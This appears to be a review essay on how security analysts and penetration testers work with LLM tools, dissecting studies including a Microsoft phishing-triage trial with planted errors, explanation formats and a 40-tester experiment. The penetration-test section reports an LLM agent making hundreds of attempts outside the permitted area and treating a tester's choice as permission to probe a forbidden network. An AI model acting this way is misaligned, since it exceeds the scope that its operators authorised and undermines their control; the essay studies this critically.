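The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model available to them in 2024, and its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model from the same family, Gemini 1.5 Pro, alongside newer ones. The models investigated 25 simulated incidents and had to answer 229 questions, such as which address had scanned the network. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 35.8% of the questions wrongly and gave up on another 26.2%. GPT-5 answered 14.9% wrongly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 11.5%, and both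 rarely gave up. Even Claude, the best of the models, answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents.

Models have also improved at handling malware incidents, the worst category in the Google study. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that filters security logs before a model reads them. With Claude Sonnet 4, the software found an average of 94% of the expected facts in 17 malware incidents, such as which computers were infected. However, the researchers asked for those facts directly. A model writing a summary has to select the facts that matter, which Gemini 1.5 Flash often failed to do.

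*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested that ability more directly. It gave 14 models the logs from 90 incidents, an average of 56,000 entries per incident, and asked for a full written account of each. The logs were synthetic but based on real incident reports. Two models, one of them among the 14 tested, scored each account against a reference, with 0.75 out of 1 meaning a good match. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored highest at 0.73.

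The strongest models diagnosed what had gone wrong almost perfectly, but they usually scored 0.7 to 0.8 on describing how the incident developed and on supporting their statements with evidence. GPT-5.4's worst accounts failed mainly because they left out or misread crucial evidence. These faults resemble the missing details and factual errors in the Google study, but the scores aren't comparable because the benchmark covers IT system failures rather than attacks, and its models worked from raw logs rather than an analyst's notes.

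A model's writing can be clearer than it is accurate. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models write about attackers and the causes of incidents, using articles that Microsoft's analysts had selected. The researchers adjusted a judge model's instructions until it agreed with experts more than 95% of the time, then used it to score the text from 1 to 5. o3-mini, now an old model, scored 4.75 for clarity, 3.66 for accuracy and 3.17 for comprehensiveness when describing attackers. It scored above 4.5 on all three when describing the causes of incidents.

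A summary can also cover every expected topic and still lack the facts. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared human and AI reports on humanitarian disasters. On one cyclone, the best AI reports covered slightly more of the expected topics than the human ones. But across three disasters, AI reports included only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day. An incident summary could have the same problem if its impact section left out how many accounts the attacker had reached.

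Tying each statement to evidence reduces invented details, even with an old model. In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) gave Llama 2 13B structured findings from attack-detection software and told it to write only what those findings supported. A program then compared the report with the findings and had the model rewrite it if fewer than 80% of its claims matched. Unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%, but no analysts read the reports. A report can pass with one claim in five unsupported, and a claim counts as supported even when the detection software was wrong.

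## Phishing verdicts with planted errors: a trial with 167 analysts

Bono measured how many mistakes analysts let through, which the Google experiments couldn't do. In a trial at Microsoft, Bono planted errors in an AI agent's verdicts on phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up a password or opening malware. Analysts missed many more attacks when the agent wrongly called them harmless. Wrongly calling a harmless email malicious had no clear effect on the analysts.

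Microsoft sells the agent to organisations whose employees report suspicious emails. Most reported emails are harmless, so analysts spend much of their time ruling out attacks. The agent uses an LLM to read each email, gives a verdict and writes a short explanation.

### Two planted errors in a queue of 25

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent agreed every time. Because the agent had made no errors to study, Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The borrowed explanation did not obviously contradict the email. The trial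 used ten planted misses and five planted false alarms.

Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, which contained one planted error of each kind.

| Emails in each queue | What they were | Agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Malicious | Malicious (right) |
| 1 | Harmless | Malicious (planted false alarm) |
| 19 | Harmless | Not malicious (right) |
| 1 | Malicious | Not malicious (planted miss) |

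The agent was therefore right in four of its five malicious verdicts (80%) and 19 of its 20 benign ones (95%). Microsoft's internal tests of the product had found similar accuracy.

The analysts came from outside Microsoft, and Bono randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | AI's verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
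| Blind | 59 | The five flagged emails first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | The five flagged emails first | Shown |

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign verdicts were correct. For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the raw text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of attachments. They had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't change an answer later.

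### Which verdicts did analysts rubber-stamp?

The control group's answers serve as the baseline.

| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Not malicious, right | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

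The planted misses caused more errors than the planted false alarms, even though over-reliance was higher for malicious verdicts (54%) than for benign ones (46%). Nearly half the control group also thought the emails behind the false alarms were malicious, so the AI can't have caused most of the errors on those emails. But only nine of the 52 control analysts missed the attack, compared with 26 of the 56 who saw a benign verdict.

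In the abstract, Bono writes that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". In the discussion, Bono omits "malicious" and makes the claim about the agent's verdicts in general. The results support only the narrower claim, because aware analysts agreed with benign verdicts much more often than the control group did, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

Even the narrower claim is less certain than it sounds. With only one planted false alarm per person, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference is wide, from about −13 to +24 points. The AI may have had no effect on how analysts handled false alarms, or an effect almost as large as the one on missed attacks. The interval for the 29-point difference is also wide, from about 12 to 46 points, but entirely above zero.

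Bono's other evidence against rubber-stamping is that Aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, about 2.8 minutes each versus 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit its listed totals of 50.5 and 56.9 only if the times are minutes per email and the totals are minutes per queue.) The extra time might reflect careful checking. However, the Aware group saw four of its five malicious emails at the start, when analysts were still learning how the folders worked, while the control group saw them in random positions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the Aware group's lack of practice.

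The order of the emails could also have affected how often analysts caught the planted misses. In the Aware group, the missed attack was always among the last 20 emails. The rest of those were harmless, and a long run of harmless emails may make people less alert. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order. Bono uses the Blind group to explain gains in productivity but doesn't report how many of the missed attacks it caught.

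### Less suspicion, not better judgement

Of the 20 emails the agent called benign, control analysts marked an average of about 7.5 as malicious, and Aware analysts marked about 3.2. The Aware analysts were less suspicious of every email in this group, including the one that was malicious.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate suspicion from skill. It measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart with

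d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people are guessing. Here the hit rate is the share of planted misses that analysts caught, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless emails that they marked as malicious. Applied to the published percentages, the formula gives about 1.3 for the control group (83% and 35%) and 1.2 for the Aware group (54% and 14%). This is only a rough calculation, because it treats each group as one person. But it suggests that the benign verdicts barely changed how well analysts could tell attacks from harmless emails. They mainly changed how much evidence an analyst needed before calling something an attack. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, the LLM pushed students in the opposite direction, towards accepting more threats.

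Analysts had good reason to trust benign verdicts more, since they knew that 95% of these were right, compared with 80% of malicious ones. Researchers who study warning systems have long separated these two forms of trust. They call responding to an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when there is no alarm "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. A company that asks its analysts for a single trust rating would not learn how much they trust each kind of verdict.

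### Why well-calibrated trust still lets attacks through

In this trial, an analyst who believes that 95% of the 20 benign verdicts are right is perfectly calibrated. But accepting all 20 lets the attack through every time, and rejecting one at random to match the 5% error rate still lets it through 19 times out of 20.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes between two kinds of loss. One comes from following an AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other comes from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Aware analysts accepted about 84% of the benign verdicts, fewer than the 95% that were right, so they didn't follow the agent too often overall. They had trouble choosing which verdicts to reject. Each analyst overruled roughly 3.2 benign verdicts on average, and only about 0.5 of those were wrong.

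The scoring also gave analysts little reason to search for an attack. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless email, because Bono wanted the scores to reflect the greater harm of missing an attack. With this weighting, the rule from Chowdhury and Tanvir is that an analyst should call an email malicious only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. After a benign verdict, the chance was 5%, so an analyst who found nothing useful in the email was right to accept the verdict.

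An analyst who copied all 25 of the agent's verdicts without opening an email would have scored 35 points out of 40. The published percentages imply averages of about 33 for the Aware group and 29 for the control group. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, from $85 for the top 10% to $35 for anyone who made an honest effort but finished outside the top 30%. Microsoft paid only $15 to people who didn't make an honest effort, which should have discouraged outright copying. Still, the scheme rewarded analysts for trusting the agent, and analysts in a real SOC may be more careful if they expect to be blamed for a breach.

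Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent such errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers planted errors in medical advice from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course and could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the flawed advice still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct advice.

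### Four false alarms avoided for 0.29 attacks missed

The published percentages allow a rough comparison of the benign verdicts' benefits and harms, which Bono doesn't make. Each queue had 19 correct benign verdicts. Aware analysts agreed with these 21 percentage points more often than the control group, so they raised about four fewer false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21 = 3.99). Each queue also had one wrong benign verdict, which added an average of 0.29 missed attacks. Showing analysts the benign verdicts therefore does more harm than good only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm (3.99 / 0.29 = 13.8).

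If a false alarm takes a colleague 20 minutes, 14 of them take less than five hours. An attack that ends with a stolen password could easily take far longer to deal with. But many missed phishing emails do no damage, because the employee who reported the message is already suspicious and nobody else opens it. A hospital and a small online shop could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same figures.

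The break-even point also depends heavily on how often the agent misses attacks. If m is the share of benign verdicts that are wrong, it is

0.21 × (1 − m) / (0.29 × m)

| Share of benign verdicts that are wrong | False alarms that one missed attack must outweigh |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 5% (the trial) | 14 |
| 2.7% | 26 |
| 1% | 72 |

The 2.7% row is probably closest to the agent's normal work. It assumes that 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Bono's original sample, and that the agent has 80% precision and recall. The table also assumes that analysts behave the same way at every error rate, although they might check less carefully if mistakes were rarer.

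These figures could be far off by chance. If the true increase in missed attacks is 46 points, the top of its confidence interval, the break-even point in the trial falls from 14 to about nine. But Aware analysts recognised six points more of the attacks that the agent had flagged. If that difference is real, they found 0.24 extra attacks per queue, which nearly cancelled the harm from the planted miss. The break-even point for the whole queue would then be almost 80.

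The benefit may also be smaller for a company's own staff. Without AI, the outside analysts wrongly marked 35% of ordinary harmless emails as malicious. They were judging another company's messages and may not have recognised its suppliers or newsletters. Analysts who know their employer's email would probably raise fewer false alarms without the agent, so it would have fewer to prevent.

### Planted errors and real ones

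Bono created the misses from attacks that the agent had identified correctly. Attacks that fool the agent in real work may also be harder for people to recognise, so the control group, which caught 83% of the planted misses, might have caught far fewer real ones. However, real misses could also be easier to spot, because an explanation the agent writes for a specific email may contain a visible mistake. For the planted misses, Bono chose generic explanations without obvious contradictions.

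Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, which is enough to compare groups but not to describe individuals. An analyst who missed the attack may always accept benign verdicts or may have been careless once. With ten planted misses in total, one or two unusually convincing emails could have affected the result. The paper doesn't report results for each email or whether experienced analysts were less likely than beginners to accept wrong verdicts.

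Bono excluded 13 further responses because they scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Three were from the Aware group, four from the control group and six from the Blind group. Excluding people because of their results can distort a trial, but these exclusions can't explain the main finding. Even if all three excluded Aware analysts had caught the planted miss and all four excluded control analysts had not, the difference would still be about 21 points.

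Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono. This matters more for the paper's productivity claims and its advice on using the agent than for the 46% figure, which isn't suspicious because it hardly makes the product look good.

### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The paper's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Most of this gain comes from emails that analysts didn't have to read. Bono asked the Aware group to judge the whole queue but then calculated what would happen if people saw only the emails that the agent had flagged. The calculation is

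attacks found per minute = (share of opened emails that are attacks × share of those attacks that the analyst recognises) / average minutes per email

An analyst without AI has to open every reported email, and only about 12% are attacks. If the agent makes no mistakes, every email it passes on is an attack, so the share of attacks among the emails an analyst opens rises more than eightfold. The overall gain is smaller, partly because analysts spend longer on malicious emails. Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

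| Share of reported emails that are malicious | Gain if the agent makes no mistakes | Gain if the agent's precision and recall are 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The 6.5 figure is based on perfect performance on 93 emails, only 11 of which were attacks. Microsoft's larger internal tests found about 80% accuracy, so 5.0 is more realistic.

The formula doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent that flagged one attack in ten and hid the other nine would get the same score as one that flagged all ten with the same precision. The figure therefore describes how efficiently analysts use their time and doesn't measure how well they protect the company.

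Microsoft did not make this distinction when it announced the product's general release. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the product's results. In the trial, recall was 88% with a flawless agent and 79% in the control group, so analysts would find about 1.1 times as many attacks, not 6.5 times as many. With an 80% accurate agent, they would find fewer than without one.

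Microsoft also advertises a 77% improvement in accuracy, which is the rise in the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, again with a flawless agent. In that scenario, precision has to be 100%, because analysts can't raise a false alarm about an email they never see. With the 80%-accurate agent, the F1 score rises by 48%.

### Closing benign verdicts without a human

Bono recommends that the agent close the emails it considers benign and that analysts review only the rest. Bono argues that analysts usually agree with a benign verdict, so asking them to check it takes up time and adds little protection. Microsoft says the agent already resolves any report it judges to be a false alarm and leaves malicious ones open for an analyst.

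But the analysts added protection. Of the 56 who saw a wrong benign verdict, 30 overruled it, whereas automatic closing would have let all 56 attacks through. The averages below apply the trial's percentages to a queue with five attacks and 20 harmless emails.

| How the team works | Emails that analysts read | Attacks missed | False alarms raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| AI gives verdicts, analysts check everything | 25 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
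| AI closes benign verdicts, analysts check the rest | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Analysts who check every email with the agent's help miss about as many attacks as analysts working without it, and they raise fewer than half as many false alarms. Automatic closing reduces false alarms further and removes 20 emails from the queue, but it adds about 0.5 missed attacks. At 1.8 minutes per email, those 20 emails take 36 minutes to read, so catching each extra attack takes a little over an hour of reading. If only 2.7% of benign verdicts were wrong, it would take about two hours. Bono's recommendation makes more sense as the agent misses fewer attacks, but a company that would pay an analyst for two hours to stop an attack should keep checking.

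The trial also didn't show that automatic closing is as safe as manual work. Bono asked whether recall would stay within about three percentage points of the manual level. With the 80% accurate agent, recall was 70%, nine points below the control group's 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four points, with a p-value of 0.497, and concludes that productivity rises without a loss of protection. But the lack of statistical significance doesn't rule out a large loss, since these figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about eight.

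The adjustment needs more explanation. Bono says that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight or nine points higher than other analysts, and they made up 20% of the Aware group, compared with 31% of the control group. That imbalance would explain only about one point of the five-point adjustment.

The best argument for automatic closing is that many companies already leave alerts unchecked. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of security alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every one. Dropzone sells AI investigation tools, so it has an interest in a high figure. Still, for a company that ignores half its reported emails, an agent that misses one attack in five could be a large improvement. The trial's control group read everything, which makes it a stricter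 baseline than current practice at many companies.

Other systems also closed alerts automatically before this agent did. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one, AACT, that learned from analysts' past decisions, closed harmless alerts and reportedly missed few real ones.

In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian trade article, Antipov (2026) accepts that AI should investigate alerts independently but wants much stricter limits on its power to close investigations. One reason is that an agent may have incomplete data. If a network log never arrived, the agent can't determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, because the lack of a record doesn't prove that there was no connection.

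An agent's mistakes are also harder to discover in closed alerts. Microsoft lets analysts open these alerts, read the explanation, change the verdict and use the correction to teach the agent. In Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations*, Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal says a human analyst remains in the loop and can audit every action. But busy analysts have little reason to read emails the agent has already closed. Their corrections will then mostly concern false alarms, because they rarely see the attacks the agent missed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that feeding such decisions back into a filter can gradually make it suppress too many alerts, or give attackers a blind spot they control.

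A company could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of closed emails without showing them the verdict. If 2.7% of benign verdicts were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about five attacks on average, and the control group's results suggest that analysts would catch most of them. The company could then estimate its own miss rate, which it needs to decide whether automatic closing is worth the risk.

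Microsoft is previewing a version of the agent, the Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent, that also handles cloud and identity alerts. It closes those it judges to be false, including some about accounts that attackers may have taken over. Microsoft's documentation cites the phishing agent's results in "controlled evaluations", but Bono's trial tested only emails. The trial doesn't show how often the agent would miss a hijacked account, or how often an analyst would notice the mistake.

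## Three smaller experiments: explanations, hard decisions and penetration tests

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts saw either the AI's verdicts with written explanations or neither, so the trial couldn't show whether a different kind of explanation would have helped them catch more mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation. People were most accurate with the kind they trusted most, but the experiment can't show whether that trust was justified.

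### Four ways to explain an alert

Rajhans, a software engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive, with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Each person used each of the four kinds of explanation for four alerts.

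| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Bars and shading for how sure the AI was | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences from a GPT model | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
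| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with written reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

A counterfactual might be that an alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. In some cases, people could also move sliders to see when the recommendation changed. This took more effort than reading a few sentences. At the published rates, an analyst with 1,000 alerts would spend 75 minutes longer on counterfactuals than on written reasons and get 70 more alerts right, which would be worth the extra time.

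But the accuracy figures rest on very little data. Each person judged only four alerts with each type of explanation, so one alert changed their score by 25 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst types is about two-thirds of an alert per person. Rajhans varied the order of the explanations but doesn't say whether the alerts rotated between them. If the same four alerts always came with the hybrid explanation, those alerts may have been easier.

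The reported statistics are also surprisingly strong. Rajhans gives an F value of 18.42 for accuracy, where F compares the differences between explanations with the random variation in people's scores. If every answer were an independent success or failure at the published rates, F would be only about 3. F could be much higher if individual scores were unusually regular, but Rajhans doesn't publish those scores.

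### Higher trust and higher accuracy without better judgement

Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it measures only how much people trusted the assistant. Calibration also depends on how often the assistant was right, which Rajhans doesn't report. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four kinds of explanation was better than none.

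Accuracy and trust can both rise even if people become worse at catching errors. Suppose an assistant gives a yes-or-no verdict and is right 80% of the time. With a dull explanation, people accept 70% of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. With a persuasive one, they accept 90%. Their accuracy rises from 62% to 74%, because most of the verdicts they now accept are right. But over-reliance, the share of wrong verdicts they accept, also rises from 70% to 90%. Rajhans's results could have arisen this way, or the better explanations could have helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Separate results for right and wrong recommendations would have shown which happened.

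Rajhans describes the 23% for the hybrid explanation as "justified" changes, but the definition counts any change of answer after reading an explanation, even from right to wrong, so the changed answers don't settle the question either.

Rajhans also says that novices trusted written reasons too much, citing more varied trust scores for this explanation and some people's uncritical acceptance of the text, but gives no separate figures for novices. Rajhans still recommends written reasons as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a second step. If novices do over-trust written reasons, starting them with a different kind of explanation would be safer.

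### A trust questionnaire with no clear source

Rajhans calls the questionnaire the "Schaffer & Barlow Trust-in-Automation scale" but doesn't list it in the references. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) collected self-report measures, and *Measuring trust* (Alsaid, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 46 questionnaires. Neither includes a scale by Schaffer and Barlow, so it is not an established instrument under that name.

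The nearest match is K. E. Schaefer's questionnaire about robots. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), it asks what percentage of the time a robot will show qualities such as dependability and reliability. Rajhans may have meant this questionnaire and misspelled the name, but this is a guess and doesn't explain "Barlow". The 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000 would have been a better-known choice. Kohn and colleagues call it the most frequently used questionnaire with a cited source. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has since tested an established trust scale and a shorter version for use with AI.

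Without the questions, readers can't tell whether a score of 77.9 means people expected the assistant to be right 78% of the time or just liked it.

### Displayed confidence when misses cost more

Rajhans counted a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being real. Nine out of ten such escalations would be false alarms, which would lower the analyst's accuracy. The explanation that gives analysts the highest accuracy may therefore not be the best one for a SOC.

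Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated how analysts following fixed rules might respond to different confidence displays at this ten-to-one ratio. They used recorded network traffic and two conventional detection models, logistic regression and a random forest.

| What the analyst sees | Assumed rule | Missed attacks / false alarms (logistic regression) | Missed attacks / false alarms (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
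| Verdict only | Escalate at 50% | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | Escalate at 70% | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence and a recommendation | Escalate at about 9% | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that raw confidence scores lead to more missed attacks. This follows from their assumption that analysts who see raw scores wait for 70% certainty. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Misses rose by 37% with logistic regression but by only 0.4% with the random forest, where the total cost fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms.

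The third display also warned analysts when the model was unsure, which the simulation defined as a score between 45% and 55%. The warning was supposed to make them escalate alerts they would otherwise have closed. But the 9% rule already escalated all of these alerts, so the warning changed nothing.

The simulation clearly shows how much the cut-off matters, but it can't show whether a real analyst who sees "12% likely to be malicious" would escalate the alert or close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment with 40 people that could answer this.

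### Students on easy and hard tasks

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) studied whether LLM help depends on the difficulty of the task. They gave six tasks to 21 master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The tasks covered topics from an entry-level security certificate, and security researchers had rated two as easy, two as medium and two as hard.

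The students with an LLM did better on routine questions. When shown one legitimate email, 88% correctly said it wasn't phishing, compared with 18% of the others. (With ten students, 88% isn't possible, but it fits seven out of eight, so two may not have answered.) They also ranked passwords more accurately and consistently answered the medium-difficulty single-choice questions correctly.

The evidence of harm on hard tasks is much weaker than the abstract suggests. Both groups did well on most of the hard single-choice questions. The main exception was a question about defence strategy, where the correct answer was to share threat information with other organisations. Several students with an LLM chose automated responses or decoy systems instead. Pekaric and colleagues don't report what the LLMs told them. The students may have followed wrong suggestions, ignored right ones, or answered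 without asking, since some didn't use the LLM on every task.

Pekaric and colleagues also write that students with an LLM often matched redundancy (backup systems) to the wrong threats. But their chart shows that all of these students matched it to ransomware, which they call a suitable use in the text.

The LLM made the students' written answers more complete and more alike. For password security, 90% of the students with an LLM suggested password managers, and 90% suggested a second login step. Only students without an LLM suggested logging in by fingerprint or face. One of them also suggested shaming phishing victims in front of their colleagues, so some of the ideas missing from the LLM group were bad. Similar answers are still a disadvantage for a team that relies on several people to notice different problems.

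### Which students benefited?

Pekaric and colleagues conclude that psychologically resilient people benefit most from an LLM. They measured resilience with six statements about recovering from stress, scored from 6 to 30 in total. The correlation between resilience and accuracy was 0.86 among students with an LLM. Among students without one, it was 0.49 and not statistically significant.

This is weak support for the conclusion. With groups of 10 and 11, a difference between correlations of 0.86 and 0.49 could easily be due to chance. On hard tasks, where resistance to bad advice should matter most, the correlation in the LLM group was only 0.26 and not significant.

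The resilience scores hardly varied. The LLM group averaged 17.9 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the "resilient" students mostly scored only a point or two higher than the rest. The scoring may explain this. Three of the six statements in the standard questionnaire are negative, and researchers have to reverse the answers to those before adding up the total. Pekaric and colleagues mention adding the answers but not reversing any. Without the reversal, a resilient student who agrees with the positive statements and disagrees with the negative ones would score about 18, and so would a student who gave the opposite answers.

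The two groups also differed in age, averaging 31.1 years without an LLM and 26.6 with one. The paper doesn't describe any random assignment, so some of the differences between the groups may have existed before the experiment.

Skill with AI may better explain who benefits. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied a contest in which people solve security puzzles to find hidden codes. Participants who knew little about such contests but were good with AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate contest experience but little AI experience solved few puzzles. However, a contest checks each code immediately, so participants can try again if an AI gives them a wrong answer, whereas security assessments rarely come with such a check.

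### Forty penetration testers

A penetration tester breaks into an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and best controlled of these experiments, with 40 testers in 20 pairs matched mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, an AI programming agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any LLM. All 40 spent eight hours testing identical copies of a company-style network and reported what they found.

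Experts then split the reports into separate claims and checked each one against the recorded evidence.

| Result | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings per tester, average | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Accepted findings per tester, median | 14 | 2 |
| High or critical findings per tester, average | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claims the experts checked | 411 | 139 |
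| Claims the experts rejected | 105 (26%) | 27 (19%) |
| Testers who went outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The tester with the LLM had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. This is strong evidence that the LLM helped, although it comes from one network and one model. Yu and colleagues also don't say whether the experts knew which reports came from which group.

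The highest individual score, however, came from a tester working without the LLM. Testers without it also found 11 high or critical weaknesses that nobody with it found. When the same LLM agent worked alone, it produced 22 accepted findings but never reached an internal system. Of the 13 testers who reached one with the LLM's help, 12 got in through the same application, which is another sign that people who use the same model may overlook the same things.

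### More findings, more claims to check

The experts rejected almost four times as many claims from the LLM group, mostly because that group made three times as many claims. Its rejection rate was 26%, compared with 19% for the other group. Some of the rejected claims described a real weakness that was already part of another finding, so not all of them were false.

If a reviewer needed 20 minutes per claim, an average report from the LLM group would take almost seven hours to check, compared with about two hours and 20 minutes for one from the other group. But the review time per accepted finding would barely rise, from 25 minutes to 27. The extra findings can therefore be worth reviewing even when an organisation doesn't have enough reviewers to check them.

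The real increase may be larger, because claims from the LLM group could take longer to check. The 20 testers left 2,250 files of records, and the evidence for one finding was often spread over several files. Yu and colleagues recommend linking every claim to the actions and results that support it. Such links would probably save reviewers more time than longer explanations would.

Of the testers' 1,131 messages to the LLM, 48% told it what to do next, about 13% asked for information, an explanation or a check, and 4% corrected an error. These figures don't include checks that testers made themselves without telling the LLM.

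Some of the checks caught serious problems. When one tester tried and failed to reproduce a reported result, the LLM corrected its test and the report. Another tester made the LLM state that nobody had fully demonstrated a suspected weakness. A third tester's report described the same weakness as an account takeover, although no takeover had occurred. Two testers reminded the LLM to look for earlier results, and it found several it had left out.

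People were less successful at keeping the LLM within the permitted area. The LLM group made 505 attempts to test something outside that area, compared with eight in the other group, although four testers made 87% of the 505. One tester picked an option the LLM had suggested, perhaps without noticing that it broke the rules, and the LLM treated the choice as permission to test a forbidden network.

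Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who had used LLMs for testing in the past year, 75% said they substantially verified the output before acting on it. There is some reason to treat this figure with caution, because it is self-reported by volunteers and a quarter of the LLM group's claims in the experiment failed review.

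In the survey, 85% of respondents would keep people involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risks and stay within safe limits, ahead of checking results. Of those who gave the LLM a goal and let it plan the steps, 43% named overstepping limits as one of their main problems, compared with 6% of those who asked only for help with small tasks.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

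Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than solving the problem alone, as Liu and Gao note. A simple model shows how much easier checking has to be. Suppose solving a case alone takes S minutes, checking the AI's answer takes V minutes, and the AI is right with probability q. An analyst who checks the answer and starts again when it is wrong spends an average of

V + (1 − q)S

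minutes. This is less than S if V is less than qS. If solving takes ten minutes and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking saves time as long as it takes less than eight minutes. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a wrong answer.

But the analyst can also accept the answer without checking it. If an undetected mistake adds 200 minutes of work, unchecked answers add an average of 40 minutes each at 80% accuracy, so even a slow check is worthwhile. At 99% accuracy they add two minutes each, and a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.9 minutes. As a tool becomes more accurate, a sensible analyst will check less often unless checking also becomes faster.

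Written reasons don't necessarily make an AI's conclusion faster to check, because they can describe its reasoning perfectly without showing that the conclusion is true. If the AI flags a login as suspicious because it came from an unusual country, the analyst still has to find out where the employee was. A counterfactual narrows the search to one fact, such as whether an address is on a threat list, but the address may be on the list by mistake.

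In the student experiment, checking an answer to the hard question required almost the same knowledge as working one out. A student who doesn't know which defence suits a threat can't easily judge an LLM's reasons for choosing one. A penetration tester can often check a claimed break-in with much less effort by repeating it.

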